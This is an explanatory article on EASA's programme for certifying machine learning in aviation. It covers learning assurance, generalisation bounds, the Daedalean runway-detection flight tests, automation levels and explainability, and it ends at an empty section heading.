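# EASA's Artificial Intelligence Roadmap and the certification of machine learning in aviation

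## What is EASA's AI programme, and why did machine learning need one?

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is the EU's regulator for civil aviation safety. It is based in Cologne and works under an EU law known as the Basic Regulation. EASA certifies the designs of aircraft, engines and equipment, approves the companies that design them, drafts the rules that the European Commission adopts, and checks how national authorities apply those rules. National authorities do much of the daily work, such as licensing pilots and overseeing most airlines. The Basic Regulation also covers air traffic management, aerodromes, maintenance, crew training and drones.

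Since 2018, EASA has run an artificial intelligence programme, mainly to work out what evidence a company must provide before a system containing machine learning may do a safety-related job. Machine learning software gets its behaviour from training on data. Proposed uses include finding the runway with cameras on approach, predicting an aircraft's climb rate for air traffic controllers, and looking for damage in X-ray images of parts. No rule forbids such systems. In the first of its two AI roadmaps, EASA (2020) judged the existing aircraft design rules open enough to allow them, provided that someone developed new means of compliance, the methods by which an applicant shows that a design meets a rule. The existing methods did not suit machine learning because of how aviation came to trust ordinary software.

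### How conventional airborne software gains approval

Engineers first identify how each aircraft function could fail, then class each failure condition by its worst effect. For large aeroplanes, the governing text is paragraph 25.1309 of EASA's certification specification CS-25. The accompanying guidance sets an acceptable average probability for each class, and industry practice assigns each class an assurance level, which determines how rigorously developers must work.

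| Failure condition | Typical effect | Acceptable probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or rise in workload | May exceed 10⁻⁵ | D |

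A fifth level, E, covers items whose failure has no effect on safety.

The probabilities suit hardware because pumps and sensors wear out at rates that engineers can measure and combine. Software fails because of errors in its design, not wear, and it fails again whenever the same situation recurs. Testing also could not measure a rate of one failure in a billion hours. To support that figure with 95% confidence, a single aircraft would have to fly for about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years, without a failure.

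Aviation therefore relies on the quality of the development work rather than a measured failure rate. Development assurance is planned, documented work that gives confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. The accepted standard for airborne software is DO-178C, published in Europe as ED-12C. Under it, engineers refine the system's requirements into software requirements, then a detailed design, then source code. They must be able to trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and each piece of code back to the requirement that justifies it.

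They also write tests from the requirements, run them, and measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. At Level C the tests must run every statement at least once. At Level B they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false. At Level A they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own. If no test reaches a piece of code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the program may contain something that nobody asked for.

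### Where the method fails for a neural network

EASA's guidance includes the example of a neural network that must find the runway in a camera image, which EASA added after a joint project with the company Daedalean. The requirement for the whole system is easy to write. It must detect the runway from certain distances, in certain weather, and give its position to a certain accuracy. But nobody can specify, pixel by pixel, what distinguishes a runway from a motorway. Engineers instead collect labelled images, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, often millions of numbers, until the outputs match the labels closely enough. The images therefore serve as the detailed requirements and the weights as the design.

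The remaining code is short and generic. It multiplies inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the output to the next layer. The same code could run a network that recognises cats. A reviewer can trace each line to a requirement such as "compute this layer", but not to "find the runway". Nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement either.

Measuring coverage then loses most of its value. In ordinary software, a branch in the code marks a place where the behaviour changes. If a warning must sound below 500 feet, some line compares the height with 500, and a tester can check it by trying values just above and just below. In a neural network, a single image exercises practically every statement of the code, and a handful of images will usually satisfy even the Level A criterion. The tester still learns almost nothing about how the network will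 handle other images. A greyscale picture of only 100 by 100 pixels can take about 10²⁴⁰⁸² different forms, and no line of code marks where among them the network's answer changes.

EASA illustrated the problem with a network that sorted pictures of wolves from pictures of dogs. It did fairly well, but it identified wolves by the snow in the background. An inspection of the code would have found nothing wrong, because the error came from the data. EASA also distinguishes this difficulty from randomness, with which people often confuse it. A trained network with fixed weights is deterministic, so the same input gives the same output. Its output for an untested input is hard to predict because it depends on how that input relates to the training data. A change too small for a person to see may alter the result.

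Even for ordinary software, nobody has demonstrated that following DO-178C at Level A achieves a failure rate of one in a billion hours. The industry trusts the standard because it can explain what each step catches, and because software built to it has a long, good service record. Machine learning has no comparable record in safety-critical flight functions, and several of the steps don't catch the errors in it that they catch in ordinary software.

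EASA expected in 2020, and confirmed in its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), that development assurance, the older method, still works at both ends of the development process. Engineers can still state and check what the system as a whole must do, and they can still verify that a finished model runs correctly in its hardware and software. The gap is in the middle, where data and training determine the behaviour. EASA proposes to fill it with learning assurance, which extends development assurance to learned systems and follows a W-shaped development process. Models that continue learning in service remain largely outside this approach. EASA found them incompatible with the certification processes of the time in 2020 and still called for a strong limit on them in 2023.

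### The programme from 2018 to 2026

EASA set up an internal task force on AI in October 2018 and published its first roadmap in February 2020. By then the agency had received its first certification projects that made limited use of machine learning. Besides technical method, EASA worried that its staff, who do not build AI systems, would know too little to judge the work of those who do. Some applicants were also new to aviation and lacked its safety habits. The agency therefore planned staff training and made innovation partnership contracts with companies, under which its experts study a project at the concept stage, before anyone applies for approval. The task force has since grown into a programme that draws on specialists from across the agency.

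The roadmap also sorted applications by how much they automate, a scheme that EASA has kept and refined. Level 1 AI assists a person, who makes the decisions. Level 2 is human-AI teaming, in which the system can decide and act on its own while a person oversees it. Level 3 is advanced automation, in which people have a limited role in the operation or none. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also listed a Level 0 for systems that process information but neither interact directly with a user nor contribute to a decision.

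EASA has worked upwards through these levels in a series of concept papers. A concept paper is non-binding guidance that states the objectives EASA expects applicants to meet before formal rules exist. It can still affect a particular project, because EASA may refer to it in the documents that settle how that project will be certified. The first paper, from December 2021, covered only Level 1. In February 2023, EASA invited comments on a draft that extended the guidance to Level 2. In his 2024 presentation *EASA Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, the programme's manager, Guillaume Soudain, counted 900 comments from 34 organisations, about half of them from industry. EASA published the finished text, Issue 2, in March 2024. It is 283 pages long, compared with 174 for the first paper.

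Proposed Issue 3 came out on 3 June 2026. It extends the guidance to Level 3, to reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. EASA (2026) described it as the last concept paper planned under the current roadmap and took comments until 12 August. EASA had already begun rulemaking, publishing its first proposed rules in November 2025. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, a news report of September 2026, said a second proposal will adapt the general requirements to individual fields of aviation.

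A small team runs this work. Soudain, a senior software expert and AI project manager at EASA in 2021, is named as the author of the first two concept papers. François Triboulet, an expert in air traffic management, reviewed both. In the agenda of its AI Days conference of August 2025, EASA (2025) listed Soudain as programme manager, Triboulet as project manager for AI assurance, Renée Pelchen-Medwed for human factors and Ines Berlenga for ethics. Giovanni Cima was managing the rulemaking task.

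### How the plans changed between the two roadmaps

| | Roadmap 1.0 (February 2020) | Roadmap 2.0 (May 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Any technology that appears to emulate human performance | Technology that, for objectives set by people, generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions |
| Techniques in scope | Machine learning, alone or combined with symbolic methods | Machine learning, symbolic methods, statistical methods and any mixture |
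| Building blocks | Trustworthiness analysis, learning assurance, explainability, safety risk mitigation | Trustworthiness analysis, AI assurance, human factors for AI, AI safety risk mitigation |
| First approvals | 2025 | 2025 |
| Single-pilot commercial air transport | 2030 | About 2035 |
| Autonomous commercial air transport | About 2035 | After 2050 |

EASA took the newer definition from the European Commission's draft of the EU AI Act. Read literally, it would include a conventional autopilot, so in practice the list of techniques determines what counts as AI. In 2020 EASA had left purely symbolic systems aside because developers still programmed them in the traditional way. By 2023 it had expanded the list because, it explained, the difficulty of meeting aviation's safety standards with machine learning was pushing some applicants back towards symbolic methods or towards hybrids of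 the two. The concept papers were slower to change, and Issue 2 still covered only machine learning.

The forecasts changed the most. Within three years, the expected date for autonomous commercial air transport slipped by at least fifteen years. Both sets of dates came mainly from industry. The first set was based on the plans of major companies in large commercial aircraft, and EASA called the 2035 date in the second set a prediction, not a formal target. The agency considered the early optimism somewhat useful because it had led to guidance being produced quickly. EASA also gave a technical reason for the delay to autonomous flight, saying the available technology lacked the adaptability, rationality and ability to handle uncertainty that such flight would need.

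That judgement dates from May 2023 and is based on the AI of the time. EASA describes its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* on its website as a document to be amended once a year, but version 2.0 was still current in August 2026.

EASA's own timetable also slipped, but by less. The Level 1 paper came out in 2021 as planned. The Level 2 guidance was due in 2022 and was finished in 2024. The target for Level 3 was 2024 in the first roadmap and 2025 in the second, but the draft came out in mid-2026. EASA planned to have final guidance for Levels 1 and 2 in 2026 and for Level 3 in 2028.

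### The four building blocks

EASA calls the whole framework AI trustworthiness, and its four building blocks divide up the applicant's work. The trustworthiness analysis comes first, and every applicant must carry it out in full. The applicant describes what the AI system does and at which level, then assesses its safety, security against attack and ethical implications. The results help determine how thoroughly the applicant must address the other three blocks. For example, an assistant that suggests a radio frequency requires less work on those blocks than a system that helps to land the aircraft.

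AI assurance includes learning assurance, the explanations that developers, auditors and accident investigators need, and the data recording that supports those explanations. The third block, human factors for AI, covers what pilots, controllers and other users must understand about an output, when they must understand it, and how they share tasks with the system. In 2020 explainability was a separate block. EASA later split it between AI assurance and human factors because an engineer looking for a fault and a pilot on final approach need very different explanations.

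EASA included a fourth block, AI safety risk mitigation, because the other three may not be enough. Engineers may not be able to open the "black box" far enough to settle every doubt about a model, and the remaining risk then has to be contained from outside the model. EASA's options included a human in command, a second, independent AI that monitors the first, rule-based software wrapped around the model, and a monitor that switches to a traditional backup when the model's output looks wrong. EASA also raised the more distant idea of licensing an AI, much as authorities license a pilot.

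## How does an applicant show that a trained model is safe enough?

EASA defines learning assurance as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The AI/ML constituent (the trained model with its surrounding hardware and software) must perform at a stated level. It must also generalise, performing well on data not used in training, and be robust to disturbed, unusual or hostile inputs.

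The method grew out of Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN), a joint project between EASA and Daedalean, a Zurich start-up. According to EASA, the project's first report, in 2020, identified the W-shaped process. Conventional development follows a V, down from requirements to code and back up through tests of ever larger parts. In the W, engineers go down through requirements and data to training, then up through verification of the trained model. They go down again to put the model on aircraft hardware, then up to verify the model running on that hardware.

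The first project's example was a system that uses a camera to guide a pilot to a runway, and EASA worked through it again in Issue 2 of its concept paper. A neural network finds the corners of the runway in the image. Ordinary software uses them to calculate the aircraft's position, and a display shows how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path. The second project, in 2021, used a system that spots other aircraft (Avionics International, 2021). Daedalean meanwhile studied and flew the landing system with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

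### Requirements and operating conditions

The applicant first writes down what the AI/ML constituent must do, including its safety, security and interface requirements. The safety assessment then determines how severe the effects of its failure could be. EASA assumed that the landing system could contribute to failures up to the hazardous class, and to more severe ones if it were connected to an autopilot.

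The assessment also needs measures of performance. EASA used precision and recall to measure how well the system detects whether a runway is present. Precision is the share of detections that are real runways, and recall is the share of real runways that the system detects. EASA suggested the Jaccard distance for the box drawn around the runway, which is zero when the predicted and true boxes coincide and one when they do not overlap.

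Under objective DA-03, the applicant must next define "the set of parameters pertaining to the AI/ML constituent ODD". The ODD, or operational design domain, is the detailed range of conditions under which the constituent is designed to work. Its parameters are more detailed than the operating conditions of the whole system. For the landing system, they include altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather, as well as the brightness and contrast of the camera image.

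*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021), the report on the FAA project, gives numerical limits for the system's operation. The system was to work from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles before the runway, on glide slopes of 2.5 to 8 degrees and within 5 degrees of the centreline. The sun had to be more than 5 degrees above the horizon and visibility more than 4 km. The runway needed a hard surface, visible markings and an entry in an onboard database.

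Most of the later evidence is only as good as this list. If nobody thinks to include wet tarmac as a parameter, counting the data later will not show that wet runways are missing. EASA's safeguards are a specialist review at the start and a reassessment of the ODD at the end, so the list's completeness depends on expert judgement.

### Building the data sets

The applicant then sets quality requirements for the data, covering their origin, accuracy, labelling and protection from corruption. The applicant must also split the data into three separate sets. Developers use the training set to adjust the model's weights and the validation set to compare versions of the model, and they hold back the test set to verify the result.

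In the landing example, annotators marked the four corners of the runway in every image. Several people independently labelled and checked the images, and reviewers sampled the results under the inspection standard ISO 2859-1. A separate group prepared the test set, and nobody labelled it until the test phase. The team also divided the images by runway and by landing. Otherwise, the test set might have contained only runways from the training data, and the network could have scored well by memorizing them.

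EASA asks whether the data are complete, meaning that they cover the ODD, and representative, meaning that they occur in the right proportions. One way to check completeness is to divide each parameter into ranges and count the examples in every combination. Eight parameters with ten ranges each, for example, make 100 million combinations. To confirm that verification is complete, EASA asks for coverage of all *pairs* of parameters, which reduces the number in this example to 2,800. That is feasible, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as low sun, a worn surface and a steep approach.

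Images raise a further difficulty, because no list of parameters describes every possible background. MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), an EU-funded research project, looked for methods. Issue 2 draws on its 2023 interim report for four of them:

- Principal component analysis compresses the data into two or three dimensions, so that a person can look for clusters and empty areas on a plot.
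- Graph-based analysis follows the combinations of features in the data and shows which ones dominate. It suits data with few dimensions.
- Entropy-based analysis looks for regions so complex that the data set probably contains too few examples of them.
- Sample-wise similarity analysis compares one data set with another, for instance training data with test data.

None of these alone provides a threshold for deciding that a model is safe enough. EASA concluded from MLEAP that models must be assessed case by case, using several methods and, usually, extensive expert work. EASA was still waiting for the project's results on robustness and generalisation when it published Issue 2.

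Every image must also be traceable to its source, through each change made to it. This replaces some of the tracing from requirement to code that is possible with conventional software. It is weaker because an auditor can establish where an image came from and who labelled it, but not which behaviour of the network it produced. EASA therefore relies on other evidence as well, including tests across the ODD and techniques for explaining the model to its developers. Balduzzi and colleagues blurred or covered parts of the runway images to see which parts influenced the output. This could reveal that a network relied on a nearby building, as EASA's wolf detector relied on snow.

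### Training and verifying the model

Before training, the applicant documents the type of model, the learning algorithm, the measure of error that training will minimise, and the performance expected on each data set. Daedalean used TensorFlow, an open-source machine learning library, on a cluster of graphics processors. Proving such tools correct to aviation standards would be a large job, so the developers relied very little on the tools as evidence of safety and mostly on testing the finished model.

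They also trained the network several times on different subsets of the data to check that its performance did not depend on a few images. EASA distinguishes this stability of the learning algorithm from the stability of the trained model, whose output should not change sharply when a sensor adds a little noise.

Robustness tests also include snow, fog and other extreme conditions within the ODD, inputs from outside it, and adversarial inputs, which are designed to make the model fail. EASA considers formal methods promising here. They can prove that no small change to a given image will alter the model's answer, but so far such proofs apply only around particular inputs.

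If a model fails a test, the developers go back to the data or the training. This can make the test set unreliable, because a team that keeps adjusting a model until it passes has in effect trained it on the test set. EASA warns that the applicant may then need a new, independent test set.

### How much a good test result proves

Objective LM-04 is short: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." The quantity to bound is the generalisation gap:

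G = |E_out − E_in|

E_in is the error measured during development, and E_out is the error to expect in operation. Under a bound, the gap between them is smaller than a tolerance ε with probability above 1 − δ. There are two main ways to obtain a bound. The numbers below are illustrations, not EASA's figures.

The first uses the complexity of the model. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis showed in 1971 that a family of models able to fit almost any pattern needs more data before its training error means much. In the form that EASA gives, with N training examples,

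G < √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. If d is one million, a modest figure for a large network, and the developers have a million images, the bound is about 0.83. A network that made no mistakes in training could then be wrong about 83% of the time without violating the guarantee. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 120 billion images. EASA concedes that for large networks the values are often too large to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data.

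The second way ignores complexity and relies on testing one fixed model. If n test cases are independent and come from the conditions of actual use, then

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

is enough to place the true error rate within ε of the measured one. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, that is about 38,000 cases. EASA recommends this kind of bound for now and acknowledges its cost, a large test set on top of the training set.

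A company can collect 38,000 images, but knowing an error rate to within one percentage point is not precise enough for aviation safety rules, which set far lower rates. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁵ therefore takes about 300,000 failure-free tests. By the same rule, supporting a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about three billion failure-free flight hours.

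A thousand video frames from one landing approach may provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent trials, because consecutive frames show the same runway in the same light from almost the same place. If glare makes the network fail on one frame, the network will probably fail on the next. Even a hundred approaches to one runway provide little evidence of how the network will perform on others.

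These formulas also assume that each condition appears in the test set as often as it will in service. Engineers have good reason to collect extra examples of fog, glare and unusual runways, because a test set rich in rare conditions is better at finding faults. But its average score no longer estimates the error rate in operation unless engineers reweight the results to match how often each condition occurs.

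The whole system's failure rate differs from the network's error rate per image. In the landing system, a conventional filter combines estimates over time and smooths out isolated errors. EASA cites this as a way to stop the probability of error from building up over an approach. Filtering works well against random errors but much less well against a misleading runway marking that affects every frame. The applicant therefore has to analyse how errors persist and how they pass through the rest of the system, as Balduzzi and colleagues did.

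### From the trained model to the aircraft

To run the trained model on aircraft hardware, engineers freeze its weights, convert it to another format and may simplify its arithmetic to save time or memory. They must show that these changes have not harmed its properties. They then repeat the performance, stability and robustness tests on the implemented version, called the inference model, and test it together with the sensors and the rest of the system.

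Existing guidance covers much of this work but is poorly suited to graphics processors. Their internal operations can interfere with one another in complex ways, and their timing can vary from run to run. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) includes an appendix on the difficulty of bringing these processors within EASA's hardware guidance. Issue 2 says they will need their own guidance.

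EASA calls the last new step "verification of verification". The applicant checks that the team used the data sets properly, that the test data cover the whole ODD and that the tests cover every requirement. Engineers then return to conventional methods to verify the complete system.

### The landing system in flight

The landing system flew in a Cessna 182 over Florida on 31 March 2021, with FAA staff watching. Balduzzi and colleagues report 18 approaches in two flights in their summary, but their appendix plots 20.

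| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| First approach, to a runway used in training | Guidance began about 1.9 nautical miles out and stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track for most of the approach |
| Deliberate sharp turns near the same runway | The system lost the runway and found it again after a few seconds |
| Four approaches to a runway absent from training | Good guidance on two; on the other two a parallel runway confused the system, and it gave none |
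| Cruise between airports | The system briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway |
| Evening approaches | FAA pilots could see the runway, but the system did not detect it |
| Final landing in low light, outside the operating limits | The system did not engage |

Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the system performed well and that they understood its failures. For example, they attributed the lost runway to the slow prototype computer, which could search for runways only once every 1.4 seconds. Most of the failures were of the safer kind, in which the pilot gets no guidance. The failure involving the river was not, although it happened during cruise, when nobody was trying to land. The team had switched off the function that detects unfamiliar images because it was unfinished.

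This was a useful demonstration but weak statistical evidence, because even 18 faultless and fully independent approaches would only have shown that the failure rate was below about one in six.

### What EASA will accept for now

An obvious objection to Issue 2 is that it sets objectives which nobody yet knows how to meet in full. EASA largely agrees. It says that current technology may fall short of some objectives and that methods for several of the hardest are not yet available at the highest levels of criticality. Its answer is to restrict the first approvals:

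- For supervised learning, which uses labelled data, EASA will initially accept no learned items at assurance level A or B.
- For unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, it will accept only level D, partly because generalisation bounds are even less mature there.
- Engineers may not lower the assurance level of an item inside an AI/ML constituent.
- The model must be frozen at approval, and the applicant must confirm that it cannot go on learning in service.

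Air traffic management has equivalent limits. EASA intends to revisit the restrictions on assurance levels as experience grows.

The limits affect even EASA's own example, Daedalean's landing system. On a large aeroplane, a function whose failure could be hazardous would normally need level B, and a system like Daedalean's could not yet be approved with its network at that level. Daedalean designed its system for small private aircraft, where the rules are more lenient.

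An applicant can still change a frozen model, but has to redo some of the work of showing that it is safe. If the applicant wants to use an approved function at another airport, EASA expects new data and expects the applicant to meet most of the training and verification objectives again. If the applicant moves the same model to a new processor, it mainly has to meet the implementation objectives again.

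Applicants will need different kinds of evidence for reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which EASA (2026) added in the proposed Issue 3. A reinforcement learning system produces its own data by acting in an environment, often a simulator, so an applicant would have to justify the simulator and the rewards. A symbolic system may have no training set, and its errors may lie in the stored knowledge or the rules for reasoning from it.

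EASA's roadmap covers large language models, which it groups with hybrid AI, but Issue 2 did not extend its guidance to that group. Issue 2's objectives for models bought from a supplier would also be hard to apply to language models. The applicant must identify and deactivate the functions it does not need, but a language model uses the same weights for thousands of tasks, so the applicant cannot simply switch off the unwanted ones.

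### Containing the remaining risk

If an applicant cannot fully meet the objectives for learning assurance or explainability, EASA allows AI safety risk mitigation, such as a monitor with a conventional backup or a switch that lets the user turn the function off. The mitigation may need to be independent of the model, so that one fault does not disable both. It cannot make up for a missing safety, security or ethics assessment.

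In its worked example of the landing system, EASA concluded that no extra layer was necessary because the applicant could cover all the objectives in full. This conclusion is in tension with EASA's own doubts about generalisation bounds. The design does include some protection, as it withholds guidance when an image looks unfamiliar or its estimated uncertainty is high. But such monitors also make mistakes, and Balduzzi and colleagues included examples of unfamiliar images that theirs had missed.

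Monitoring continues after approval. The applicant decides in advance which data to record and which thresholds would show that a design assumption no longer holds. The operator of the landing system could compare the system's output with GPS and, where available, the airport's radio landing aid, and keep the cases where they disagree. The records can also reveal drift, a gradual change in the conditions in which the model operates. A frozen model cannot adapt to drift, so the company has to retrain it and verify the new version. Service records will also cover many flights on many runways, in conditions that weren't selected in advance, which test sets can't easily do.

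## How much may the AI decide, and what must people understand?

A thoroughly tested model can still contribute to an accident if a pilot misreads its output or stops checking it. EASA therefore classifies each AI system by how much authority it takes from its user, and sets objectives for what the user must be able to see, understand and override.

### Who decides, who acts and who can override

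The scheme builds on a model of automation that Raja Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000. They divided work into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it. EASA added authority, which it defines as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval.

| Level | What the AI does | What the user can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Gathers or analyses information | Makes every decision | Pointing out other aircraft |
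| 1B, assistance | Suggests a decision | Makes every decision | Proposing a diversion route |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts, and sometimes decides, within a task pattern fixed in advance | Check every decision and intervene in every action | Configuring the aircraft for landing |
| 2B, collaboration | Takes some decisions fairly independently and can exchange tasks with the user | Intervene in every action, with partial authority | Virtual co-pilot |
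| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts with little supervision | Override after an alert, when safety or security requires it | One person supervising several drones |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts alone | Nothing, as there is no user | Fully autonomous flight |

Issue 2 of the concept paper, from 2024, had no Level 0, which is for background processing that feeds no decision. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft of Issue 3, describes Level 0 as part of that draft. According to the post, the only difference between Level 0 and Level 1 is direct contact with a user.

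A system keeps the same level permanently, even if it does less in some phases of flight. EASA wants the level to reflect the most the system can do, and tells applicants to choose the higher level when in doubt. It also tells them to classify the main tasks that the system shares with its user. If they classify small functions instead, they may give the system too high a level because of an internal step that no pilot was meant to supervise.

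The boundary between Levels 1B and 2A is not always clear. One of EASA's cases is an assistant that suggests the next radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or corrects. EASA puts it at Level 1B, even if the accepted frequency then goes straight into the radio. But EASA also says that Level 2A includes systems that automatically carry out what the user has decided, such as setting up the aircraft for an approach. In both cases the machine carries out a person's decision. The difference may be that a wrong frequency matters less than a wrong flap setting, although EASA accounts for severity separately, through the assurance level.

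An experimental taxiing system from Boeing raises a similar problem. It listens to the ground controller's instructions, reads them back, plans a route and, once the crew confirms the route, steers the aircraft along it. It sends the readback without asking the pilots, which is authority characteristic of Level 2B. The case study in EASA's paper nevertheless classifies the system as Level 2A on the grounds that a system should get the level it most resembles. That contradicts EASA's instruction to use the highest level that applies. The choice of level affects the amount of work, because EASA wrote its teaming objectives mainly for Level 2B.

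### Working as a team

EASA illustrates collaboration with a descent in which the AI controls speed, using the throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot controls the aircraft's attitude and trim. Only one of them handles each task at a time, and the pilot does not touch the throttle.

The allocation scheme is the full set of tasks that the AI could receive, and the allocation pattern is the set it has at a given moment. The scheme is fixed at both 2A and 2B. At 2A the designer also fixes the patterns in advance, while at 2B the pilot and the system can change them during the flight. For instance, a busy pilot might tell the system to handle the radio until landing.

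Dividing a descent this way is difficult because speed and attitude affect each other. If the pilot lowers the nose, the aircraft accelerates and the AI has to reduce thrust or add drag. The AI's target speed must suit the path the pilot is flying, and the pilot must know what the target is.

EASA therefore requires shared situation awareness at Level 2B. The system must combine data about the aircraft, its surroundings and the user into a "situation representation". EASA chose this term so as not to attribute human awareness to a machine. The system must help the pilot keep track of events, and the shared picture must reflect the pilot's own. It must also be able to change its representation at the pilot's request.

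Other objectives are in tension with this. The system should detect when a pilot or controller is following a poor strategy in a complex situation, and propose a better one with reasons. It should also detect poor decisions under time pressure, perhaps from stress in the user's voice. But if the system has adopted a pilot's mistaken picture of the situation at the pilot's request, it is no longer an independent check on that picture. EASA lets the user reject the system's proposals, which gives the user the final decision but doesn't determine which picture the system should use afterwards.

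Users can speak naturally to an AI system without learning special commands, but EASA warns that natural speech leaves more room for misunderstanding and may lead users to expect too much of the system. A restricted vocabulary with fixed grammar reduces errors, but users must memorise it. If an applicant chooses natural speech, the system must detect misunderstandings from the user's replies and actions, and then resolve them. It must also stay silent while the user is talking to someone else.

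The most ambitious case in Issue 2 is Proxima, a hypothetical virtual co-pilot for a large airliner with a single pilot. A task force of EASA's scientific committee invented it because EASA knew of no compelling Level 2 example outside research. In the scenario, the autopilot fails during an approach to Frankfurt, and the pilot has to fly by hand. Proxima can meanwhile manage the navigation computer, talk to air traffic control, lower the landing gear and deal with the failure. It monitors the pilot's workload and physical state through cameras and other sensors, and adjusts its help accordingly.

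Proxima is also supposed to detect when the pilot is incapacitated. At that point nobody aboard can supervise it, but the user's ability to intervene defines Level 2. A system meant to carry on and land by itself would be using Level 3 authority, so under EASA's highest-capability rule it should be classified at Level 3 from the start.

### Explanations for engineers and explanations for pilots

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. It sets separate objectives for engineers and for pilots, who need different explanations.

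Development and post-operations explainability is for engineers, certifiers, maintenance staff and investigators. The applicant must identify who needs explanations and choose methods that meet those needs. EASA expects the explanations to strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, expose any remaining bias and help rule out unintended behaviour. Some methods explain the model as a whole, for example by finding the images that most strongly activate part of a network. Others explain a single output, for example with a saliency map that highlights the pixels that most influenced it. EASA treats these methods as examples, because they mainly suit networks that process images.

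The system must also estimate the level of confidence in its output and check that its inputs are still within the operational design domain. For investigators, it must record enough to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and to show where communication with the user broke down. On an aircraft, the recording has to survive a crash. EASA notes that the record may need to include additional voice recordings, or images of what users did at their workstations.

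The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots' unions, told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that nobody should use pilots' operational data to punish them or for commercial gain. It wants any use of the data to require pilots' collective consent.

Operational explainability is for the people using the system. EASA considers existing cockpit rules sufficient at Level 1A, because the user's work barely changes, and adds objectives from Level 1B upwards:

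- **Content:** The explanation must let users judge whether a decision or action is appropriate. It might give the goal, the circumstances the system took into account, the sources of its data, or a trade-off between cost and risk.
- **Detail:** The applicant must adapt the amount of detail to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's general trust in the system.
- **Timing:** Users should hear in advance about an action that affects the flight. If the system is about to lower the landing gear, for example, the crew needs to know first because the aircraft will fly differently. In an emergency the explanation can wait until afterwards.
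- **Validity:** The applicant must ensure that the explanation is valid.

The last objective may be the hardest, and EASA suggests no method for meeting it. A saliency map can look convincing without showing what drove the output, and a fluent written explanation can be even more misleading. On the objective about detail, EASA reasons that users who trust a system may accept a shorter explanation, but those users are the most likely to miss its mistakes.

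### Do explanations improve decisions?

Explanations may not help people notice when an AI is wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. The participants were not pilots or controllers, who have training and professional habits of checking, so the result may not fully apply to aviation.

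*Beyond Recommendations* (2024), by Zelun Tony Zhang and colleagues, tested decision support with 32 professional pilots in scenarios where they might have to divert to another airport. Some of the support gave recommendations, and some supplied relevant information continuously while the pilots were still thinking. The continuous support helped pilots think beyond the system's limits, and they decided faster when they had both kinds. This suggests that designers should put less effort into justifying a finished answer and more into helping pilots before they have formed a view. FOR-DEC AI, from Kairós Aeroespacial, a finalist in EASA's 2026 competition for AI systems, follows a similar idea. AVweb described it as a cockpit system that helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty.

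### Errors, excessive trust and loss of skill

EASA expects AI to change the kinds of mistakes people make. A pilot may act on a wrong suggestion without checking it, or leave a task undone because they believe the AI is doing it. A pilot who has to approve dozens of AI actions may also press the wrong button more often. Applicants must design the system to make such errors less likely, to tolerate those that still occur, and to help users notice and correct them.

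For large aircraft, these objectives extend an existing rule, CS 25.1302, which requires cockpits to help crews avoid and manage errors. Air traffic management has no equivalent rule for equipment design, so EASA refers applicants in that field to non-binding methods from European research programmes and from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation.

The applicant must ensure that the system "bears no risk of creating overreliance". EASA counts reliance as excessive when the user is no longer able to oversee the system, and tests must confirm that users still can. But users who are able to check the system may not keep doing so. A pilot who knows that an evaluator is watching may examine every suggestion, then stop checking after a thousand correct ones on ordinary flights. A single test before approval can't detect that change, but monitoring in service might.

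Loss of skill is a slower version of the same problem. The applicant must assess which skills users may lose, provide training or practice to preserve them, and check that users remain proficient. EASA expects more of this at Level 2B than at 2A. Airlines and air traffic control providers bear most of the cost, since they have to keep paying for practice in tasks that the AI normally performs. In a 2026 paper, EASA also told other authorities that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that they should ask whether the human's role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

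### What the ethics assessment adds

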